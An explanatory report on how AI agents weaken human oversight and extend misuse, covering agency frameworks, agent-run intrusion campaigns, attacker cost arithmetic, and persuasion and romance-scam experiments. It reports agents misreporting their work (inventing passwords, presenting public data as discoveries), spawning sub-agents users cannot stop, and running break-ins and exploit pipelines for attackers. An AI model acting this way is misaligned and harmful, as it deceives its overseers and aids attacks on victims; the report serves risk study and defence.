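# How AI agents can extend the reach of malicious actors, weaken human oversight and cause slow, scattered harm

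## What AI agents are and why removing the human matters

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world to reach goals over many steps, with little human direction. A system that compares flights, pays for one and emails the itinerary is much closer to being an agent than a chatbot that explains how to book a holiday. Most agents in use in 2026 consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, joined to software that lets it search the web, run code, edit files or send messages. Researchers who study the risks worry that agents extend what malicious people can do, that users and institutions come to depend on them more than their reliability warrants, and that some of the harm appears late or only when someone adds up many small cases.

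A "human in the loop" is a person who must decide or approve before a system's action takes effect. Agents are appealing because they can act without one, and this is also where these worries start.

### Agency as a matter of degree

No single definition of an agent commands agreement, and Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, did not try to draw a line between agents and everything else. They named four characteristics and proposed that a system has more agency the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

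- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how to do it.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a person mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

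Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, clicks on the results, reads the papers, looks through the bibliographies, notes what is relevant and edits the text. Each step happens only if the researcher takes it. A more agentic system receives only the topic. It finds and opens the papers itself, uses what it finds in one reference to decide which to follow next, and keeps only the material that serves the review. WebGPT, an early language model that could browse the web, already did some of this. The researcher specifies the goal but not the method, and the system's choices shape the document without the researcher having to act on each one.

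Chan and colleagues add that the user of such a system would neither need to say which papers were relevant nor be able to. The user saves work by giving up control over which papers are chosen. If the agent leaves out an important paper, a user who has not read the literature has no way of knowing.

Agency in this sense differs from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product in front of them, so the 2023 paper classes them as autonomous but not as agents. A workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives a similar account, in which more agentic systems pursue more complex goals in more complex environments, plan and adapt independently, and act directly.

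By either account, a language model on its own is not much of an agent. It becomes one largely through "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives the model a memory, tools and a way to plan, and calls it repeatedly until the task is done. The same model can therefore be used in a harmless writing aid and in a program with access to a bank account.

An AI agent typically involves several parties. The developer builds the system, either by training the model or by writing the scaffolding around it. The deployer runs it and offers it to users, and may be a different company from the developer, as when Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its own products. The user gives the instructions. A tool provider maintains an outside service the agent uses, such as a flight-booking site. The deployer can in principle see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while the tool provider sees only the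 requests that reach its service, and the user may see only the ticket. Some users run agents on their own hardware, so no separate deployer can see what those agents do.

### The argument from the missing human

A year later a largely different team took up the question of what follows when the person drops out. The argument of Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, can be set out in steps:

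1. As agents become more capable, faster and cheaper, people will find it easier, and competitively attractive, to hand over tasks that humans now do.
2. Without a human in the loop, an agent may take many consequential actions in rapid succession, with significant effects before a person notices.
3. Without a human guiding each action, the user's own expertise limits the agent's performance less.
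4. So wide use of agents may worsen existing risks and introduce new ones, and managing them requires information about where, why, how and by whom people use agents. The authors call this information "visibility".

The second step is about time and the third about skill. Between them they yield most of what the paper fears.

Misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, follows mainly from the point about skill. CSET contrasts a chatbot that advises a would-be hacker, who must still carry out the advice, with an agent that conducts the intrusion itself. Once a system can run a whole task, an untrained person can attempt things that used to demand an expert's knowledge and time. The human in the loop here was a bottleneck, not a safeguard, so removing him helps the attacker. The 2024 paper says that if agents were as capable as human scientists, they might help groups that lack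 the expertise to develop biological or chemical weapons. The argument does not establish whether any agent comes near that level.

Honest users may also rely too much on agents that supply skills they lack. Someone with no legal training who uses an agent for legal work is badly placed to notice its mistakes. Chan and colleagues add that human alternatives, such as hiring a lawyer, may become slow and expensive by comparison, so people may use agents in high-stakes matters because they have no other practical option. Switching off a faulty agent may also disrupt processes that depend on it or put its users at a disadvantage to competitors who keep theirs running. In a plain-language summary of the paper, *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan writes that in the extreme case, some agents in the financial system might become too essential to shut off, like banks that governments consider too big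 to fail.

The third risk is delayed and diffuse harm. The 2023 paper calls a harm delayed if its cause does not have an immediate impact. The 2024 paper roughly defines an impact as diffuse if it is hard to observe and most apparent in aggregate across many cases. Harms may be delayed because users give agents long-term goals, and diffuse because many organisations automate the same kind of process. In the paper's example, the worst damage from a biased hiring agent might be a pattern visible only across many companies.

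This last derivation is looser than the other two because it rests more on long-term goals and wide deployment than on the speed of an agent or the skill of its user. Removing the human takes away someone who might have noticed a slow problem early, but a recruiter who approves each decision at one firm would not see a pattern spread over a thousand firms. Putting a person back in the loop is therefore a weak remedy for diffuse harm, which is presumably why the authors ask for long-term tracking of how people use agents.

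The argument's second step also depends on the assumption that reviewers check what they are asked to approve and are able to refuse it. Without both, approval doesn't prevent harm. When reviewers approve everything, they provide less protection than the argument suggests, so removing them makes less difference.

The paper lists two further dangers that can magnify the others. Agents may interact badly with one another, as automated trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010, and an agent may create sub-agents that its user does not know about and cannot easily stop.

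### Does talk of agency excuse the people responsible?

Some critics object to describing software as an agent because they think it draws attention away from the company that built it. Chan and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2023. They reply that agency and responsibility are separate, and that a principal (the party who delegates a task) can answer for its agent, as an employer does when a court finds it liable for negligent hiring after an employee causes harm. They also argue that it is misleading to suggest that designers fully control what a machine-learning system does, and that anyone who thinks software cannot have agency will fail to recognise when people are giving up their own.

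The reply is right conceptually, since the four characteristics neither assign nor remove blame. The employment comparison is shakier in practice. An employee usually has one employer, whereas an agent has a developer, a deployer, a user and often several tool providers, each of whom can blame the others. CSET lists how existing principal-agent frameworks apply to AI among the legal questions that may be contested. The comparison shows that the law can hold principals responsible, but not which one, or whether any of them will be held responsible in practice. The 2023 paper partly acknowledges this by calling for attention to economic incentives and company culture as well as individual fault.

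Another objection is that forecasts of increasingly agentic systems are "techno-deterministic", meaning that they treat the technology as inevitable and as the force that shapes society. That would give developers an excuse and regulators a reason to give up. The authors accept this danger but reply that people can campaign to ban some uses of agents while also studying how to limit the harm if the campaign fails. They concede that such research may itself add to the sense of inevitability, and the only remedy they offer, careful framing, is weak.

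The same paper gives a better answer elsewhere, where it explicitly states that ceding decisions to machines would be the result of collective human choices. Its reasons for expecting more agentic systems are mostly profit, military rivalry, scientific prestige and weak regulation, along with the chance that agency emerges unplanned as models improve. All but the last are human arrangements, so a forecast based on them describes what people will do if nobody changes the incentives.

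### How far agents have come

In 2023 the same authors expected developers to overcome agents' technical limits, or to ignore those limits under pressure to deploy. By early 2026 agents could work on a task for much longer. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) contrasts customer-service agents on older models such as GPT-4, which typically handle simple requests and retain no information from earlier steps, with research agents on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, which keep track of their progress through long research projects. Even so, 68% of practitioners in a survey Stein cites restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a human intervened.

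Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied what agents have access to. Most large agent developers support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which small programs called servers offer tools to agents. Stein collected 177,436 of these tools from public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, and used a language model to sort them into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Fourteen people checked samples of the sorting and agreed with it 81% of the time.

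Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the sixteen months. The growth came largely from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, so the most consequential access also tends to be the least restricted. Software work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools serve medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration, but in finance, the number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

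These figures are only indirect evidence of how people use the tools. A download records an installation, not an action, and Stein counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. The numbers may mainly reflect what developers are trying out, and only 36% of the tools are action tools when each tool is counted once. The figures also don't show whether a person approves each use of a tool. Stein notes that an agent's autonomy depends on its configuration, so the same coding agent can ask permission at every step or run through many steps from one instruction. The study is good evidence that letting agents act on the world directly has become technically easy and popular, but it cannot show how often they do so without human involvement.

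### How experts rank the risks

The broadest recent comparison of the risks themselves is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round. For each of 24 risks, experts with relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the following five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

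The experts rated weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks at 21% if organisations and governments continue their current practices, and at 12% with pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. More experts (26.8%) named this risk among their top three concerns than any other. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of 24 by severity but eighth among top concerns. The study has no category for delayed or diffuse harm. The nearest are probably concentration of power, with an 18% chance of catastrophe under current practices, and inequality and unemployment, which still had an 11% chance even with mitigation.

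These experts, at least, did not let the idea of a machine that acts become an excuse for overlooking the people behind it. They judged AI users and the affected public most vulnerable across nearly all the risks, and assigned the highest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, though it also calls for some caution. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues do. Saeri and colleagues report that the estimates agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, so a risk rated at 21% could be closer to 2%. The questions also covered AI in general rather than agents specifically. "Overreliance" included emotional attachment to chatbots, while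 handing key decisions to machines fell under a separate heading, loss of human agency. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts may have found it easier to imagine a security disaster crossing the scale's thresholds than a gradual social change doing so. This may partly explain the gap between cyberattacks, near the top of the ranking, and overreliance, near the bottom.

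## How agents make computer intrusion cheaper and wider

Computer intrusion is the easiest area in which to check the argument from the missing human against events. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed ranked cyberattacks near the top, and during 2026 investigators found many campaigns in which agents carried out most of the work. The cost of at least one campaign has been estimated. Most of these agents got in through old, well-known weaknesses, but they made searching for such weaknesses far cheaper.

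### The attacker's budget

Someone who breaks into computers for money has reason to attack a target when

*p* × *V* > *L* + *C*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of a success to the attacker, *L* is the labour cost and *C* is the computing cost. Dividing both sides by *p* gives (*L* + *C*) / *p*, the smallest *V* that makes an attack worthwhile. A target worth less than that is fairly safe even if its security is terrible.

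AI agents can make small targets worth attacking by lowering the cost of each attempt. In a hypothetical example, a competent intruder needs eight hours to examine a website, could earn $50 an hour doing something else, and gets into one site in twelve. Each attempt costs $400 in lost earnings, so each success costs $4,800. A small shop whose customer records would sell for $1,000 isn't worth attacking. If an agent does the same work for $4 and succeeds equally often, each success costs $48, and attacking the shop becomes profitable.

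An agent also turns most of the labour into a fixed cost. A person who breaks in by hand spends time on every target, while someone who runs agents spends it mainly at the start, on setting up the software and writing the instructions. If that preparation costs *F*, and the agents then attack *n* targets at a computing cost of *c* each, the condition becomes

*p* × *V* > *F* / *n* + *c*

and the labour per target shrinks towards nothing as *n* grows.

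The human work that remains takes less skill. The security company CrowdStrike studied four attackers, active between May and August 2026, who had left their own servers publicly accessible. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは* (2026), the least skilled attacker, who knew little about security, got into government domains and private organisations by giving 819 ready-made sets of instructions from a public repository to Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. CrowdStrike concluded, with moderate confidence, that agents may be turning basic intrusion into a commodity.

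Speed affects the sum mostly through *p*, because a defender with less time is less likely to install a fix or shut the intruder out. The FBI issued an alert on 13 November 2026 about ARTEX, an open-source framework that coordinates AI agents. Its author released it for authorised security testing, but some intrusions with it went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). The FBI also said that the tool lets small groups run several campaigns at once and people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks.

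The model fits thieves better than it fits spies. An intelligence service may want one ministry's files at almost any price, so cheap labour won't affect whether it tries to get them. Cheap labour may still let the service target many more organisations with the staff it has.

### A hundred breaches for about $5,000

Reuters described the best-documented example in October 2026, in an article that NDTV also ran as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, was scanning the internet for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source program that sets several agents to work on a problem together. He found about two dozen in malicious use and could watch their operators at work. The busiest operator, a Chinese speaker, started on 25 September with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. About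 three weeks later, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, many of them online shops, and had succeeded at more than 100.

Fagerland estimated that the campaign used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill for their models. That comes to about $4 for each site attacked and at most $50 for each site breached. *One Hacker, $5,000, More Than 100 Breaches*, a promotional article in The Ritz Herald, gives a similar average from NorForge itself, about $5 a task including failures, and a success rate of around 10%.

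Successful intrusions typically took the agents about 23 hours each, so a hundred of them amount to about 2,300 hours of work. That would take one person more than a year of 40-hour weeks, not counting time spent on the 1,100 sites where the agents failed. A human expert might well be faster per site, but no single person could have covered the whole list in three weeks.

The $5,000 covers only model use. It leaves out the operator's time, any servers they rented, and the development of Cairn, which its author gives away. Even if the operator spent 100 hours on preparation, at the $50 an hour assumed above, the total would only double to $10,000, or $100 per breach.

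The larger omission is the cost of turning a breach into money. The aim was apparently lasting access to shopping and payment systems for later theft, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*. Someone would still have to carry out that theft, sell or launder the proceeds and risk arrest. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took, if any. The campaign therefore shows that breaking in was cheap, which bears on the right-hand side of the inequality, but it provides very little evidence about *V* or whether the intrusions were profitable.

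The price per breach also depends on how many of the claimed breaches were real. Reuters identified the victims from the operator's Cairn records. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, confirmed a breach of a standalone product-support site. Deere, the farm equipment maker, said it had taken remedial action and had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information. Cummins, which makes engines, was investigating a possible attack on a site run by an outside vendor. Two smaller businesses acknowledged that the attacker had compromised them, and the others did not reply. For most of the hundred claimed breaches, the public evidence is a log that the agents wrote. If a third of those claims were false, each real breach cost about $75.

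The sites that the companies described were mostly at the edges of their operations, where one would expect cheap attacks to hit. The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against overlooked systems such as supplier portals, staff tools and legacy services. A target once too small to bother with can therefore be a neglected system at a very large company as well as a small shop. In KSL's *Expert*, Adam Marre, the chief information security officer of the security firm Arctic Wolf, warns that small firms can no longer count on attackers to find them uninteresting.

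Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google's threat analysts called the cost of premium models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. Some attackers avoid this cost by breaking into a company's cloud account and running models at its expense. Fraudulent charges in some of these cases passed $100,000 in a single day, and in the worst they reached $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026) reports that stolen access then sells for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens on Russian- and Chinese-language markets.

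The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents searching for credentials to AI services, and that the campaign used stolen credentials to pay for the models running those agents. Such an attacker's *C* is close to zero only because someone else is billed for the models.

### How often the attacks succeed

Cheap attempts help an attacker little if they almost never succeed, and success rates vary widely. In July 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a Chinese-speaking attacker had used a mix of agents and manual work against more than 460 targets. Unit 42 could confirm only three successes. Its senior director of threat research, Andy Piazza, said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that most of the AI attacks his team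 saw were "not very successful".

Two of the ARTEX campaigns were more successful. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) attributes one to Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike tracks. In the other, a China-aligned group used a compromise at the backup service ConnectWise to try to access its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts.

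| Campaign | Targets tried | Known breaches | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking attacker, reported July 2026 | over 460 | 3 | under 1% | IT Brew |
| Vapor Panda, with ARTEX | over 200 | at least 9 | about 4% | iAfrica |
| ConnectWise customers, with ARTEX | over 2,250 | at least 162 | about 7% | iAfrica |
| Online shops and others, with Cairn | over 1,200 | over 100 | about 8% | NDTV |

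The rates are not strictly comparable. The ConnectWise attackers had already compromised a supplier that their targets trusted, and a "known breach" may be one that an investigator confirmed or one that an agent logged. Press reports of CrowdStrike's figures for Vapor Panda also differ widely. The Vanguard USA reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days, but it and the other account may cover different periods or count different things.

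Even so, the table gives some idea of how much the cost of a breach depends on *p*. At $4 an attempt and the success rate in Unit 42's case, a breach would cost around $610 instead of $50. An attacker would then need more valuable targets, though $610 is still far less than it would cost to pay a person to make some 150 attempts.

### The shrinking human share

Anthropic published two cases in 2025 that mark the start of this development. In the first, from August, one attacker used Claude Code for nearly every step of extorting at least 17 organisations. The attacker wrote a standing file of instructions with a cover story and a scheme for ranking targets, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025). The agent broke in, sorted through the stolen data, worked out from the victims' finances how much to demand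 and drafted the ransom notes. One person thus did work that would ordinarily take several people, though by Anthropic's account the attacker still directed the campaign closely.

The second case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. People chose the targets and built the framework in which the agents ran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Automate Cyber-Attacks With AI-Powered Claude Code* (2025), Anthropic estimated that the agents then did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made four to six critical decisions per campaign. The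 group got into a small number of the targets.

The model also made mistakes. According to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), it sometimes invented passwords and presented publicly available information as a discovery. The attackers therefore had to validate all claimed results carefully, Anthropic wrote in a passage included in Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*.

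The "80 to 90%" figure can overstate how far agents replaced human skill, because it measures the share of tasks they did. If the remaining tasks include choosing the target, judging whether a result is genuine and deciding what to do next, the operation still needs an expert. GTG-1002 had experts, so its case is better evidence that agents let experts do more than that agents can replace them.

The campaigns of 2026 needed less of that supervision. In the second quarter, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated an attacker who used a coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass credential theft in under six hours. The attacker stole thousands of credentials, and the agents handled technical problems without manual help. One of the four attackers in CrowdStrike's study broke into at least 15 Argentine medical institutions using two agents,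 one to choose the actions and one to carry them out.

In September Unit 42 described a break-in where a person set the goals and agents did in under ten hours what would normally take a human operator about two weeks. According to ITmedia's *2週間の侵入作業を10時間未満に圧縮 AIエージェント“フル活用”の攻撃の全貌* (2026), the attacker also tried to plant a back door in the files that configure the victim company's systems, but a strict rule about changes to those files blocked the attempt.

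Better models are presumably part of the explanation, but so is the low price of each attempt. An agent that makes up a password can try it, see it fail and move on for perhaps a few cents. When attempts are that cheap, an attacker can tolerate many errors that would frustrate an employer. GTG-1002's operators had to check results because they wanted particular secrets from particular organisations, but an operator who will settle for any hundred shops out of 1,200 can leave most of the checking to the agents.

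### Automating a stage and automating an attack

Whether any attack has yet been fully automatic depends on where we say an attack begins and ends. An attack involves choosing targets, preparing tools, finding a weakness, getting in, reaching whatever is valuable, taking it and turning it into money or intelligence. An agent may carry out one or more of these stages alone while people handle the rest.

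In September 2026 Google wrote that it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets. Two months later, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it reported the first case it had seen of attackers automating both the discovery and the exploitation of weaknesses with no human involved. Its analysts found an exposed server that held a system named exploit_agent, which turned newly published security fixes for popular web software into attacks on sites that had not yet installed them. The server also held data stolen from victims, mostly French media, entertainment and education websites. A note in the configuration described the work as a pilot.

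This fully automates the middle of an attack, where speed matters most. Anyone who studies a fix carefully can work out the flaw, so attackers try to exploit it before everyone has installed the fix. Google did not claim that the whole attack sequence had been fully automated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* says the November report expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, which implies that they had not yet arrived. Yet Google's own announcement of the report is titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* and promotes the company's defensive product.

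Fagerland made a stronger claim than Google's analysts. He told Reuters that commercially available agents could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. He had watched agents fail to get in through a company's main application, look for related systems by themselves and get in through one of those after hours of trial and error. The two positions do not necessarily conflict, because Fagerland was talking about intrusions, each of which ended once the agents had access. The operator had already chosen the kinds of site to attack and the general method, and the theft was still to come.

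Tests on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, can also show how many stages of an attack an agent can link together. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a range on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* reports that agents were making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios. Testers know about every attempt, including the failures, which is an advantage over field reports. A range can show that an agent can complete a long attack without help.

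Results from a range are weaker evidence about what would happen at a real company. The designers of a range make sure there is a route to the end, whereas a well-kept network may not have one. Unless they also simulate defenders who watch and respond, an agent loses nothing by being clumsy and easy to detect. A range therefore measures something close to *p* under favourable conditions. It doesn't measure *V*, because it has no customers to defraud or secrets to sell.

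### Old weaknesses and conspicuous tools

On 24 November 2026, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting were new, and the frameworks they used gave them no capability beyond what a typical attacker could already get, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC's annual review, published three weeks earlier and drawing on 337 incidents, had similarly found that none of the AI use the agency observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack, as techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports.

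These findings count against the claim that agents have invented new forms of intrusion, but not against the cost model, which doesn't depend on new weaknesses. The hypothetical shop with $1,000 worth of records had the same flaws before and after the price of an attack fell. The NCSC itself described the frameworks as an uplift in capability, and explained that they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little to run at scale. Typical attackers can also already do things that beginners can't. The least skilled attacker CrowdStrike described got into government systems using nothing that would surprise an expert.

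Google's findings are much the same. Its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers were still mostly going after known, unfixed problems, but with much greater speed and scale. But Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits, or attacks on flaws that had no fix yet, in August 2026, against an average of 8 a month in 2025. The monthly average for 2026 was only 11, so August may have been exceptional, and the count doesn't show how many of those attacks involved AI.

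If the weaknesses are old, people already know how to fix them, and the NCSC believes that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. In the model, this means defenders can still do a lot to lower *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but they have to lower it much further when attempts are cheap. If an attempt costs $400, a target worth $500 to a thief stops being attractive once *p* falls below 80%. If an attempt costs $4, the target remains attractive until *p* falls below 0.8%. Security that used to be good enough because it made break-ins tedious loses much of its value, since tedious work doesn't deter agents.

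Google and the NCSC also agree that the tools are easy to spot. Google says the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and they leave recognisable traffic and traces in code. Unit 42 reached the same view in November in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), which describes intrusions across several platforms in which agents used standard tools and left distinct traces.

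Triggering alerts is a real handicap against an organisation with people watching its systems at all hours, but it matters less elsewhere. The FBI warned that ARTEX may trigger alerts but leaves defenders little time to coordinate before the attackers reach their goal. At a small firm, an alert may go unread. The targets that agents have made worth attacking are probably also the least likely to notice an intrusion. Google and the NCSC both expect stealthier tools, or at least allow for them.

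### Who counts the attacks

Most of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Anthropic and Google make the models and also argue that defenders will need them. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, NorForge and Arctic Wolf sell security, and fear of attacks helps their sales. That doesn't make their findings false, and some of them run against the companies' apparent interest. Anthropic publicized the misuse of its own product, and Piazza of Unit 42 told reporters that the attacks mostly failed.

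The public agencies are only a partial check, because they draw on some of the same companies. The FBI alert cites more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels, a count from the security firm Censys, and nobody knows how many of them belonged to criminals. Several accounts of the alert also inflate a figure, saying that the ConnectWise attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers, whereas IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that these were attempted sign-ins. Amazon admitted that it could not verify what the agents in its records claimed to have achieved on other people's systems.

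Stronger evidence comes from sources that had no commercial reason to report these intrusions. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The attackers mostly used ARTEX and stole about 8.2 million records. SharkNinja confirmed that an agent had broken into one of its sites.

Evidence about these campaigns also comes disproportionately from careless operators. Fagerland found exposed copies of Cairn, CrowdStrike found open directories, Google found an unprotected server, and Unit 42 learned of its July case because the attacker's agent accidentally published its files. More careful operators may be achieving more with the same tools, or may have decided that such noisy tools are not worth using.

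Counts of victims by size, from before and after attackers began using agents, would help settle whether agents widen the range of victims. The NCSC reports a "marked rise" but gives no number, and the rise could consist of more attacks on the same sorts of organisation. For now, the claim that agents reach victims whom human attackers would have left alone is based on the low cost of each attempt and on the support pages and small shops that appear in the attackers' own records.

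## Fraud, persuasion and biological weapons

Software can do almost all the work of a computer intrusion, so cheaper software lowers the cost of nearly the whole crime. Other harms depend on labour or skills that seem harder to automate. A romance scam takes weeks of friendly conversation, an influence campaign needs people who can change minds, and a biological weapon needs someone with practical laboratory skill. Agents must be able to replace that labour or skill to multiply what bad actors can do in these areas.

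### Weeks of conversation

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts someone online for weeks or months, then steers them to a fake investment site. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in such operations, mostly trafficking survivors from compounds in South-East Asia. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and chatted with them. Once a victim trusted the operator, senior staff took over to get the money.

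Each fraud attempt has a high labour cost, so gangs ration their operators' time. Operators drop people who have little money, reply rarely or stay suspicious. Someone with only a few hundred dollars to lose is therefore fairly safe, for the same reason that small shops used to be safe from hackers. An agent that could hold the conversation cheaply would remove that protection.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an agent could build the necessary trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, exchanged text messages with two partners they believed were people. One was an agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The other was a person recruited from the university and trained for six hours in the scammers' approach. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the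 volunteers, and the humans persuaded 18%. The volunteers also gave the agent higher trust scores, by a margin that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007).

The compliance figures are weaker evidence than they appear. In a group of 22, they mean that about ten people complied with the agent and four with the human. Because every volunteer had both partners, an exact paired test would reach the usual 5% threshold only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the agent. The requests also differed. The humans recommended a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app, which some people may have found more useful.

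The trust result is firmer, but the humans were beginners. A scammer with months of practice, working under threat of violence, might do better. The volunteers had also agreed to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas many of a real scammer's targets never get past the first few messages. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an agent can keep up a friendship for a week and get a small favour out of it, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent could talk someone out of their savings.

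Criminals were already using AI in more limited ways. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT daily to polish and translate messages and draft replies. Some gangs were experimenting with having one worker use AI to answer several victims at once. But no insider described a scam that ran without people. Insiders said that trafficked labour still cost less than AI models, and they thought that taking the victim's money at the end was too important to leave to a machine.

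That price comparison may not last, and raids on the compounds make human labour riskier for the gangs. Existing filters would do little to slow a switch to AI. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial moderation tools on 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations, and none identified any of them as a scam. The messages in such conversations are just friendly until someone mentions money.

### Fraud without a conversation

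Some fraudsters can steal money without winning anyone's trust. In November 2026 CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, warned that AI-assisted attacks had led to unauthorised payments at banks, other financial companies and firms that handle payouts for businesses and government-linked schemes. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attackers tampered with business records and approvals, and legitimate systems then paid out the money.

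The Cairn campaign against online shops had not reached this step of turning access into cash. In an earlier advisory about attacks on Indian financial firms, CERT-In said agents had cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours. The Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre described the unauthorised transactions in such attacks as "multi-crore" (a crore is ten million rupees).

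The cases also show a limit of human approval as a safeguard. With the record falsified, a person who had to approve one of these payments would have had little reason to refuse. Checking only the payment would not have caught the earlier change to the record.

CERT-In did not say who the attackers were in the incidents it described in November, or how much money they took. "AI-assisted" could mean that agents ran the operation or that a person used a chatbot for part of it. CERT-In's warning is therefore good evidence that AI-assisted intrusion leads to theft, but weaker evidence that agents can carry out an entire theft on their own.

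### Changing people's minds

Winning a political argument seems to take more talent than chatting with a victim for weeks, which mostly takes time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against increasingly skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all. They published their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

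In the first three experiments, paid online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

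| Human persuaders | Number | Shift over control (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

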